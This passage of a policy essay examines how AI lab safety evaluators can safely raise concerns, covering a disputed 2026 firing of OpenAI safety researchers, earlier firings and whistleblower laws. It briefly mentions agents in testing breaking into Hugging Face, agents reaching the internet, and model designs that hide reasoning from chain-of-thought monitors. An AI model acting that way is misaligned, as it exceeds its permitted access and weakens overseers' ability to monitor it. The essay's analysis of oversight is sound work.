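One part could be a short anonymous survey, sent every month to safety staff at several labs, asking whether they had withheld a concern. When an official next dismissed fears of losing control of AI, researchers could compare evaluators who work on that danger with colleagues at the same labs who test for something the official had not mentioned, such as child safety. Suppose the share withholding a concern rose from 20% to 30% among those who work on loss of control, and from 20% to 24% among the child-safety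 testers. The estimated effect would be

(30 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 6 percentage points.

This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption could not have been defended in September 2026, when a famous resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts all concerned the same danger and came within about a week of each other. The survey would have to be running before an episode begins and cover several episodes.

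An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could ask evaluators to imagine working at a fictional lab and randomly assign each of them one of four news stories, in which the president either dismisses safety concerns or doesn't mention them, and the lab's chief executive either dismisses or endorses them. Each participant would then be told that, a week before a launch, she learns a safety test was flawed. She would say whether she would raise the flaw with her manager, the chief executive or a reporter, and whether she would start looking for another job. She would also estimate her chance of changing the decision and her risk of punishment, and predict how colleagues would treat her.

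If people speak up mainly because they hope to be heard, the chief executive publicly dismissing their concerns should discourage them a lot, and the president doing so should have very little effect. If fear of the government matters most, the president's remarks should discourage people from talking to reporters but hardly affect what they tell a manager.

The main obstacle is the number of evaluators. Suppose 70% would raise the flaw with the chief executive after reading an endorsement. The table shows roughly how many participants are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70%, at the usual 5% significance level.

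| Share who would raise the flaw after a dismissal | People needed per story | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 360 |
| 60% | 350 | 1,400 |
| 65% | 1,370 | 5,500 |

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and many of them don't test models. A study across several labs could probably detect a fall of 20 points but not a fall of five. Giving each participant several cases, with a different story before each, would make better use of a small group, though some participants would guess the study's purpose.

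Asking people what they would do is also a poor substitute for observing what they do, so the researchers could give participants a draft system card containing an overstated safety claim and ask for written comments to the fictional lab's leadership. Reviewers who did not know which story each participant had read would score how plainly the comments described the problem. If the evaluators behaved like Kempner's scientists, nearly all would mention the flaw, but those who had read a dismissal would describe it more gently.

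## What happens when a company fires safety staff?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they repeatedly mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential and say OpenAI's reasons were vague or a pretext.

### The leak inquiry

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes the jobs they did. Balesni's work included alignment evaluations, so he was the closest of the three to an internal safety evaluator. Korbak studied whether people can monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

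A Wall Street Journal investigation, also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the events before the firings. During the summer, some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

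By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Greenblatt was also helping METR read the logs from the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. OpenAI staff therefore had an approved reason to talk to Greenblatt about the breach while he was campaigning on another sensitive subject.

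On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

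### Two accounts

OpenAI first accused the three safety researchers it fired of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. After the three published their letter, the company's research leaders replied that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

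| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | Repeated breaches of clear policies | Vague or a pretext, with nothing in writing |
| Contact with outsiders | Part of the problem, but not all of it | Part of their jobs, and they shared nothing confidential |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
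| Wang's access to an executive's inbox | No objection to the access itself | OpenAI gave it as the reason for firing her |
| Raising safety concerns | Never a reason for firing anyone | Staff who do so could be next |

Neither side denies that the researchers talked to outsiders, that OpenAI examined their phones, or that it told them they had lost its trust. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and whether the rules were clear at the time. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Both sides could be partly right, because a general confidentiality rule can be clear without specifying what an employee may tell an auditor who is already reading the company's logs.

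The explanation for Wang's firing is the most puzzling. She had access to the executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked OpenAI to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The messages appeared in her own inbox, she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and she told the executive within minutes. If OpenAI did not object to her access, it may have objected to what she opened or to what it thinks she did afterwards. In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

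Nobody has publicly established who leaked the information about Astra. The three researchers deny it, as does Greenblatt, and OpenAI does not accuse them of it in its reply to their letter. The researchers argue that they had no motive because the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies. This argument is only moderately persuasive, since someone who opposed a secret design might also hope publicity would stop it. It is also unclear whether the researchers could have refused to unlock their phones without losing their jobs.

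The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. But later that month he said part of him hoped it was just "a badly executed investigation" by paranoid people who had slept too little, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A serious third possibility is that investigators believed they had found a leaker and treated disappearing messages as proof of guilt, without anyone wanting to punish a critic.

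### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Greg Casar of Texas, who led the group, set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions.

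OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the lawmakers' letter by early December. It may have replied privately, and it had no legal duty to reply. The lawmakers belonged to the minority party and wrote five days before an election. OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar about the Hugging Face breach, but his office called that reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs.

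*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats gain subpoena power when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigation file, which would be much more informative than another statement from either side.

### Earlier firings

In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says it fired her. Two months later, Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for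 evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking in April 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shown to three outside researchers. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him it fired him rather than warning him because of that memo. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. If his account is accurate, it contradicts OpenAI's October 2026 claim that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

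In early 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, whom Tech Brew identifies as a safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). The radio station KFGO reports that OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

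In each of these disputes, the employer gave a reason unrelated to the employee's warning. That reason could be a pretext or a legitimate ground for firing someone who was also a critic. The cases are not a representative sample, because reporters seldom cover the firing of an evaluator who never criticised anyone. There seem to be no comparable public cases involving safety evaluators at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs.

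### Why outsiders can rarely prove retaliation

Showing retaliation requires establishing that the company would have treated the same conduct more leniently from a less critical employee. Outspoken safety researchers often talk to more outsiders and handle more sensitive documents than their colleagues, which gives them more opportunities to break a rule. A high rate of firing among critics could therefore result from either retaliation or ordinary enforcement.

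Suppose 60 employees had used Signal to talk to outsiders, 10 of them were prominent critics, and the company fired three people, all critics. If all 60 had behaved equally badly and the company had chosen three at random, the chance of its picking only critics would be

(10 × 9 × 8) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.35%, or about 1 in 285.

That would be strong evidence against bad luck if OpenAI's investigators had been choosing at random. But they were looking for whoever had leaked information about opaque model designs, so the people who had campaigned against those designs were natural suspects even if nobody wanted to punish them.

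The best comparison would be with the other employees the security team called into meetings in September. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with Greenblatt and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Only OpenAI has the records needed to check this. It could also point out that 394 of its employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, which shows that wanting the industry to be able to slow down was not enough by itself to get someone fired.

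Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation vary widely. In a survey of more than 7,600 Australian public servants, about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it (Brown, 2008, *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*). *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

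Much of this gap probably exists because the two studies counted different kinds of reports. The Australian survey included many minor matters that managers could settle quietly, while the American study included only large scandals. An evaluator who tells her manager about a faulty test is closer to the Australian cases, and one who fights executives over a secret model design is closer to the American ones. Both figures rely on the accounts of whistleblowers, who may have blamed retaliation for decisions that had other causes.

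Talking to outsiders seems to make punishment worse. *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) compared 33 cases and found more extensive retaliation against people who had taken their concerns outside the organisation. All 33 had been wrongfully fired, so the comparison doesn't show how likely retaliation was. The OpenAI researchers also differ from these whistleblowers because talking to outsiders was part of their work.

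### What their colleagues learn

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, they can have a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished stay silent after seeing or hearing about the punishment of others. Colleagues do not know what the three did, only that people who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs and say they followed the rules.

Suppose an evaluator has $5 million in unvested shares and used to think a conversation with METR had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting her fired, for an expected cost of $50. After October she puts the chance at 1 in 500, which raises the expected cost to $10,000. She would probably avoid most such conversations, including many that OpenAI would have approved. If the company explained that it had fired the three for sending out a particular kind of document, her estimate for an ordinary conversation might fall most of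 the way back to $50, even if she thought the punishment was too harsh.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a similar argument about free speech in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Courts make mistakes and people cannot predict their decisions exactly, so a cautious speaker also avoids lawful statements that a court might find unlawful. OpenAI's public defence does little to reduce this uncertainty. Its research leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but an employee cannot tell whether the company thought her former colleagues had made such mistakes or done something much worse.

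How witnesses respond also depends on whom they sympathise with. In *Survivors' Reactions to Layoffs* (1987), Brockner and colleagues used an experiment and a survey to study people who kept their jobs during layoffs. These survivors reacted worst when they identified with the people laid off and thought the company had treated those people badly. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers probably identify with the three who were fired, while a product engineer who worries about leaks may feel safer without them. Layoffs are an imperfect comparison because people who are laid off aren't accused of misconduct.

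There is also evidence that the cost of losing a job keeps people from reporting problems. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that increases in American states' unemployment benefits, which make being fired less costly, led to more complaints to regulators about workplace safety. Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would not make up for lost shares in an AI lab, so the fear of losing shares could be a much stronger deterrent.

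Direct evidence from OpenAI is limited. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and the most worried colleagues may be the most likely to contact him. The firings also cannot explain all the caution at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

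### Secrets worth keeping

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs, because they are very valuable to rivals and spying is a realistic danger. Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive OpenAI meetings. OpenAI is also fighting Apple in court over trade secrets. On 27 November, it accused Apple of continuing to access former employees' personal devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. The complaint is awkward because OpenAI had recently asked to look through its own researchers' phones, although those researchers still worked there.

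Secrecy can also protect the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors. If details of a design that hides a model's reasoning became public, competitors could copy it and start the race that Korbak, Wang and Balesni were trying to prevent. A lab that never fired anyone for leaking would also find it harder to trust its evaluators, and might show them less of the material they need.

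OpenAI already had a policy on raising concerns, which it revised and then published in January (OpenAI, 2026). AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But a policy for reporting problems does not cover what a researcher may say to an auditor during routine work. The three had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

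OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors partly answer this question. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the assessors can ask to talk to more people. The three former employees consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

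This rule is fairly clear, but it would not help a frightened evaluator much. If she is not on the list, she cannot speak to Apollo without OpenAI learning about it. It is also unclear whether she would break a rule by approaching Apollo first. Clear rules are only valuable if they also leave people enough room to speak, since a company can remove all uncertainty by forbidding every useful conversation.

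Under its arrangement with METR, by contrast, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's team unless it falls into an excluded category. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Under such a rule, Korbak could have discussed the agents' logs with METR without worrying, and anyone who passed on Astra's design would have known it was forbidden. Balesni's proposal would still have been difficult to judge, because it concerned model designs but, by his account, contained no secrets.

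A fuller set of rules would also answer the practical questions that caused trouble at OpenAI. The answers below are examples, and a lab could reasonably choose stricter ones.

| What an employee needs to know | A clear answer |
|---|---|
| What can I tell an approved assessor? | Anything outside three named categories |
| Which channels can I use? | Company Slack, or a Signal account that keeps messages for a year |
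| Who decides a doubtful case? | A named person, in writing, within one working day |
| What happens if I make a mistake? | No firing for a first accidental breach that I report within a day |

The rule on channels would protect both sides. Disappearing messages make it harder for a thief to read old conversations, but they destroy evidence that could clear someone of leaking. The written approvals would matter most to someone like Balesni, who says senior people supported his work but may find it hard to prove. If Wang's account is accurate, the last rule would have protected her from losing her job over the email.

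Detailed rules have drawbacks too. They take time to write, a dishonest employee could study them for gaps, and nobody could have foreseen everything that would come up in an investigation as unusual as the one into the Hugging Face breach. But the company could keep a general ban on deliberate leaking alongside the detailed rules, and could tell anyone it fires, in writing, which rule she broke. Where the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the board's Safety and Security Committee could read the file and tell staff whether any of them would have been fired for the same conduct.

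## What protects an evaluator who speaks up?

The contracts an evaluator has signed partly determine whether she can safely raise a concern. For years, contracts mattered more at AI labs than whistleblower law, because the law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and most of the dangers that worried safety staff did not involve breaking the law.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, pay they had already earned.

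Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox revealed the agreements in May, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, but Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed for it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he did not know he would when he refused to sign.

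Other companies have used similar clauses. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them and would not use them to stop people from raising safety concerns. Meta has enforced such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her critical memoir because of her severance agreement. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. She was not a safety evaluator, but her case shows that a contract can restrict what a former employee says publicly without preventing her from testifying to Congress.

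In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts or vested pay to prevent criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets still protected. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

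### California and New York

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most internal safety evaluators, but not contractors. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

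SB 53 protects an evaluator who speaks up if she reasonably believes that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. She doesn't have to think the incident is likely, but a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face might be too small to qualify.

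An evaluator is also protected if she reasonably believes the company has broken SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who thinks the company has misrepresented her results in a system card may therefore have a case even if she doesn't expect harm on the scale of 50 deaths. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

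Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The monthly updates could make reporting seem less futile. In court, an employee must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if she had not made the report.

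New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Evaluators there must rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's in some ways. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors. But employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their supervisor before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious.

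Other states may find it harder to adopt protections like California's. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The White House objected to the bill as a whole, not to its whistleblower section. Congress could also weaken California's protection indirectly. An early version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from setting their own requirements for AI risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If California could no longer require a company to publish an honest framework, an evaluator would have fewer violations to report. The version that Rep. Lori Trahan outlined in November would preserve state laws that are more protective.

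### Europe

The EU's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report breaches of the Act, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, including employees, former employees, job applicants, freelancers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

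A whistleblower can go straight to the authorities without telling her employer first. The European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. If she reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, her employer has to prove that the harm was unrelated to the report. This greatly helps someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, who could not see the company's investigation file.

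The Directive also protects some people who go public, unlike the American rules for AI workers. A whistleblower is protected if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These protections are close to what the *Right to Warn* signatories asked for.

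The main limit of the EU Whistleblower Directive is that it protects evaluators only when they report a breach of EU law. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, but not a danger that the AI Act doesn't address. The Act exempts much research and testing on models before they go on the market, so the Directive may not cover a concern about an unreleased model. The Directive also gives little protection to evaluators in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety.

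### The American bill

Federal protection for AI workers exists only as a proposal. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, employers could not retaliate against someone who reported an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. The second is either a breach of federal law or

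> any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger

to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger standard would fill the largest gap in American law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses this standard, but only for government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen before someone may speak up. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an evaluator who had noticed in advance that OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face and had told the government.

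However, the wording defines a violation as a *failure to respond* to a danger, and when an evaluator first tells her manager about a problem, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The company's lawyers could argue that she reported a danger and not a violation, though a court would probably look at the law's purpose and protect her anyway. Adding "or any substantial and specific danger" to the definition would remove the ambiguity.

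Evaluators might also have weaker protection because reporting problems is their job. According to a Grassley press release carried by Capitol Releases, federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their duties face a harder test when they claim retaliation. The AI bill makes no such distinction. It uses the standard from airline whistleblower law, which only requires an employee to show that her report contributed to the punishment. An evaluator's ordinary test report could therefore be protected if it concerned a danger or violation the bill covers.

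An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the employer to a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. An evaluator on a salary of $400,000 who won after two years would get $1.6 million in doubled back pay. The bill does not mention shares, so she might have to argue separately for $5 million in shares that would have vested.

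No contract could waive these rights, and companies could not force a claim into private arbitration. Grassley introduced the bill partly because he thought severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from going to the government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Under the bill, Kokotajlo could have told Congress anything it covered, whatever he had signed, but OpenAI might still have been able to make his shares depend on a promise not to criticise it in public.

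The bill has many supporters but has not passed. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chair a letter of support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debating its defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*, but debate could not begin without 60 votes.

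In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes many bills failing that way before the election recess, and Grassley's attempt also failed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed the bill as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the final defence bill at the start of December. If the protections don't pass by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

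### An unsafe test, reported four ways

Suppose an evaluator discovers that agents in a hacking test can reach the internet, and she fears they will attack outside companies. No one has been harmed yet, and she is not sure anyone has broken a law. The table shows whether she would have protection, depending on where she works and which of four people she tells.

| | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
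|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | If she reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic or the company has broken SB 53 | On the same grounds, for the state Attorney General or a federal authority | No, unless it is a federal body | No |
| New York (labour law) | If she reasonably believes there is a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law | On the same grounds, usually after telling her manager | No | No |
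| EU (AI Act and Directive) | If she reasonably believes there is a breach | On the same grounds, without telling her manager first | Not normally | Only if official reporting fails, or in some urgent or exceptional cases |
| Federal bill (not law) | If the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger | On the same grounds, and also for members of Congress | No | No |

Telling her manager is the best protected choice, but the evaluator in California would benefit from reading her company's published safety framework first. If the company has promised to isolate its tests from the internet, she can report a broken promise instead of estimating whether an attack might cause $1 billion of damage. In New York, she would need to explain why an attack on a software company endangers public health or safety, which would be easier if the agents could reach a hospital. Under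 the federal bill, a danger to national security would also count.

An evaluator who reports a concern to the government in California would be safer going to the state Attorney General than to the emergency-services office. That office collects reports of AI safety incidents, but it is not one of the recipients listed in SB 53's whistleblower section.

METR or Apollo might understand an internal evaluator's concern better than any regulator, but telling METR would not count as telling a regulator or a manager, even if METR was already testing the same model under contract. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models, is a partial exception. Telling it should count in California because it is a federal authority, but it might not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under the federal bill because it does not regulate companies. None of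 these American rules would clearly have protected the conversations with an outside researcher that preceded OpenAI's October firings.

Speaking to journalists is the riskiest choice everywhere. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring later spoke to The New York Times. California law might have protected their emails, if their jobs and the risk they described met SB 53's conditions, but not their conversations with reporters.

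The European route to the press could also be too slow. If the evaluator had told an authority in late May 2026, she would normally have had to wait until late August to go public, but the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. To go public before the break-in, she would have needed to rely on the exception for imminent or manifest danger, and a judge might have found that danger less clear in June than it was to everyone by August.

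### The same warning from a contractor

Red teamers often work for contractors, and their protection depends on how they are employed, regardless of the danger they found. SB 53's whistleblower section does not cover these workers. New York protects freelancers who are not themselves employers, and the EU protects staff of contractors and subcontractors.

The federal bill would give independent contractors the same rights as employees, but under the bill an employer is someone who pays the worker for work. If a lab pays a testing firm and the firm pays the red teamer, the firm is clearly her employer but the lab may not be. She would be protected if she raised a concern with her boss at the firm. If she raised it with a manager at the lab, that manager might not count as working for her employer, and in that case the lab could legally stop using her.

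A lab that disliked questions from an evaluator at an outside organisation like METR could withdraw the whole organisation's access instead of punishing her. She would still have her job, but her colleagues could lose theirs if the work ran out. Crowd workers hired abroad through a data-work platform would have even more trouble using an American law against an American lab.

### What the companies promise

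A company can protect its staff more widely than the law requires. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This promise goes further than the federal bill, but it doesn't release staff from their duty of confidentiality. An Anthropic evaluator could publicly call the company's testing rushed, but she might break her contract by quoting a test result to prove it.

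The same policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer himself could go to the board, which was important because he helped make release decisions. OpenAI's published policy gives more detail on how to report a concern and allows staff to go to government agencies.

xAI's August 2025 framework mentions protection for staff who tell government agencies about *imminent* threats to public safety. An evaluator who expected trouble in a year's time would get little comfort from that. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that prohibit retaliation, but these are not designed for disputes about dangerous models. No Chinese lab seems to have published a policy on raising AI safety concerns, which does not establish that its staff have no internal route.

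Even a generous policy is weaker than a law if the company can rewrite the policy or judge its own compliance. An employee might be able to sue if the company violates the policy, but she would have to persuade a court that it was part of her contract.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

The most serious objection to stronger protection is that staff could give away valuable or dangerous secrets. This is a good argument against letting them send model designs to reporters whenever they are worried, but it applies only weakly to protecting reports to a manager, who usually works under the same confidentiality rules, or to a regulator that can keep the information secret.

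The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who reports a danger that is legal may not have this immunity. The AI bill would protect her from retaliation for such a report, but it doesn't explicitly add immunity under trade-secrets law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to any report the bill protects.

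Another concern is that people will make unfounded claims. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill's text is slightly stricter. It requires a reasonable belief, so a sincere evaluator with no evidence for her fear might not be protected.

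Some employees will misuse even a reasonable-belief rule. A poor performer who expects to lose his job could report a danger so that his firing looks like retaliation. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment. Protection based on what employees believed produced more truthful reports, but also more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports made the participants playing prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. A stricter rule that based protection on facts reduced these problems.

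That is a real drawback, but protecting people on the basis of belief makes more sense for evaluators than for most groups. They usually have transcripts and scores that others can check, and proof of a danger may come only after the accident they are trying to prevent. A lab could also limit the damage by investigating quickly, since a fraudulent report does less harm if a competent colleague can dismiss it in an afternoon.

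### Do laws and rewards make people speak?

Experience with an earlier law suggests that a right to sue may not reassure people much. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies, and complaints go through the Labor Department under much the same standard of proof as in the AI bill. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that the department's investigators decided in the law's first three years. Many other cases settled, and some of the employees who lost probably had weak claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees did not expose a larger share of large frauds after the law passed.

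The hypothetical evaluator who wanted to delay a launch expected a $50,000 benefit from speaking up and a $100,000 cost, based on a 2% chance of losing $5 million in shares. If a law gave her a 20% chance of recovering half of her loss, the expected cost would fall by only 10%, to $90,000, and she would still keep quiet. A law could help her more by deterring the company from firing her. If it cut the 2% risk by more than half, speaking up would be worthwhile. But a law would do little about colleagues who avoid her or managers who ignore her, which are often stronger reasons to keep quiet.

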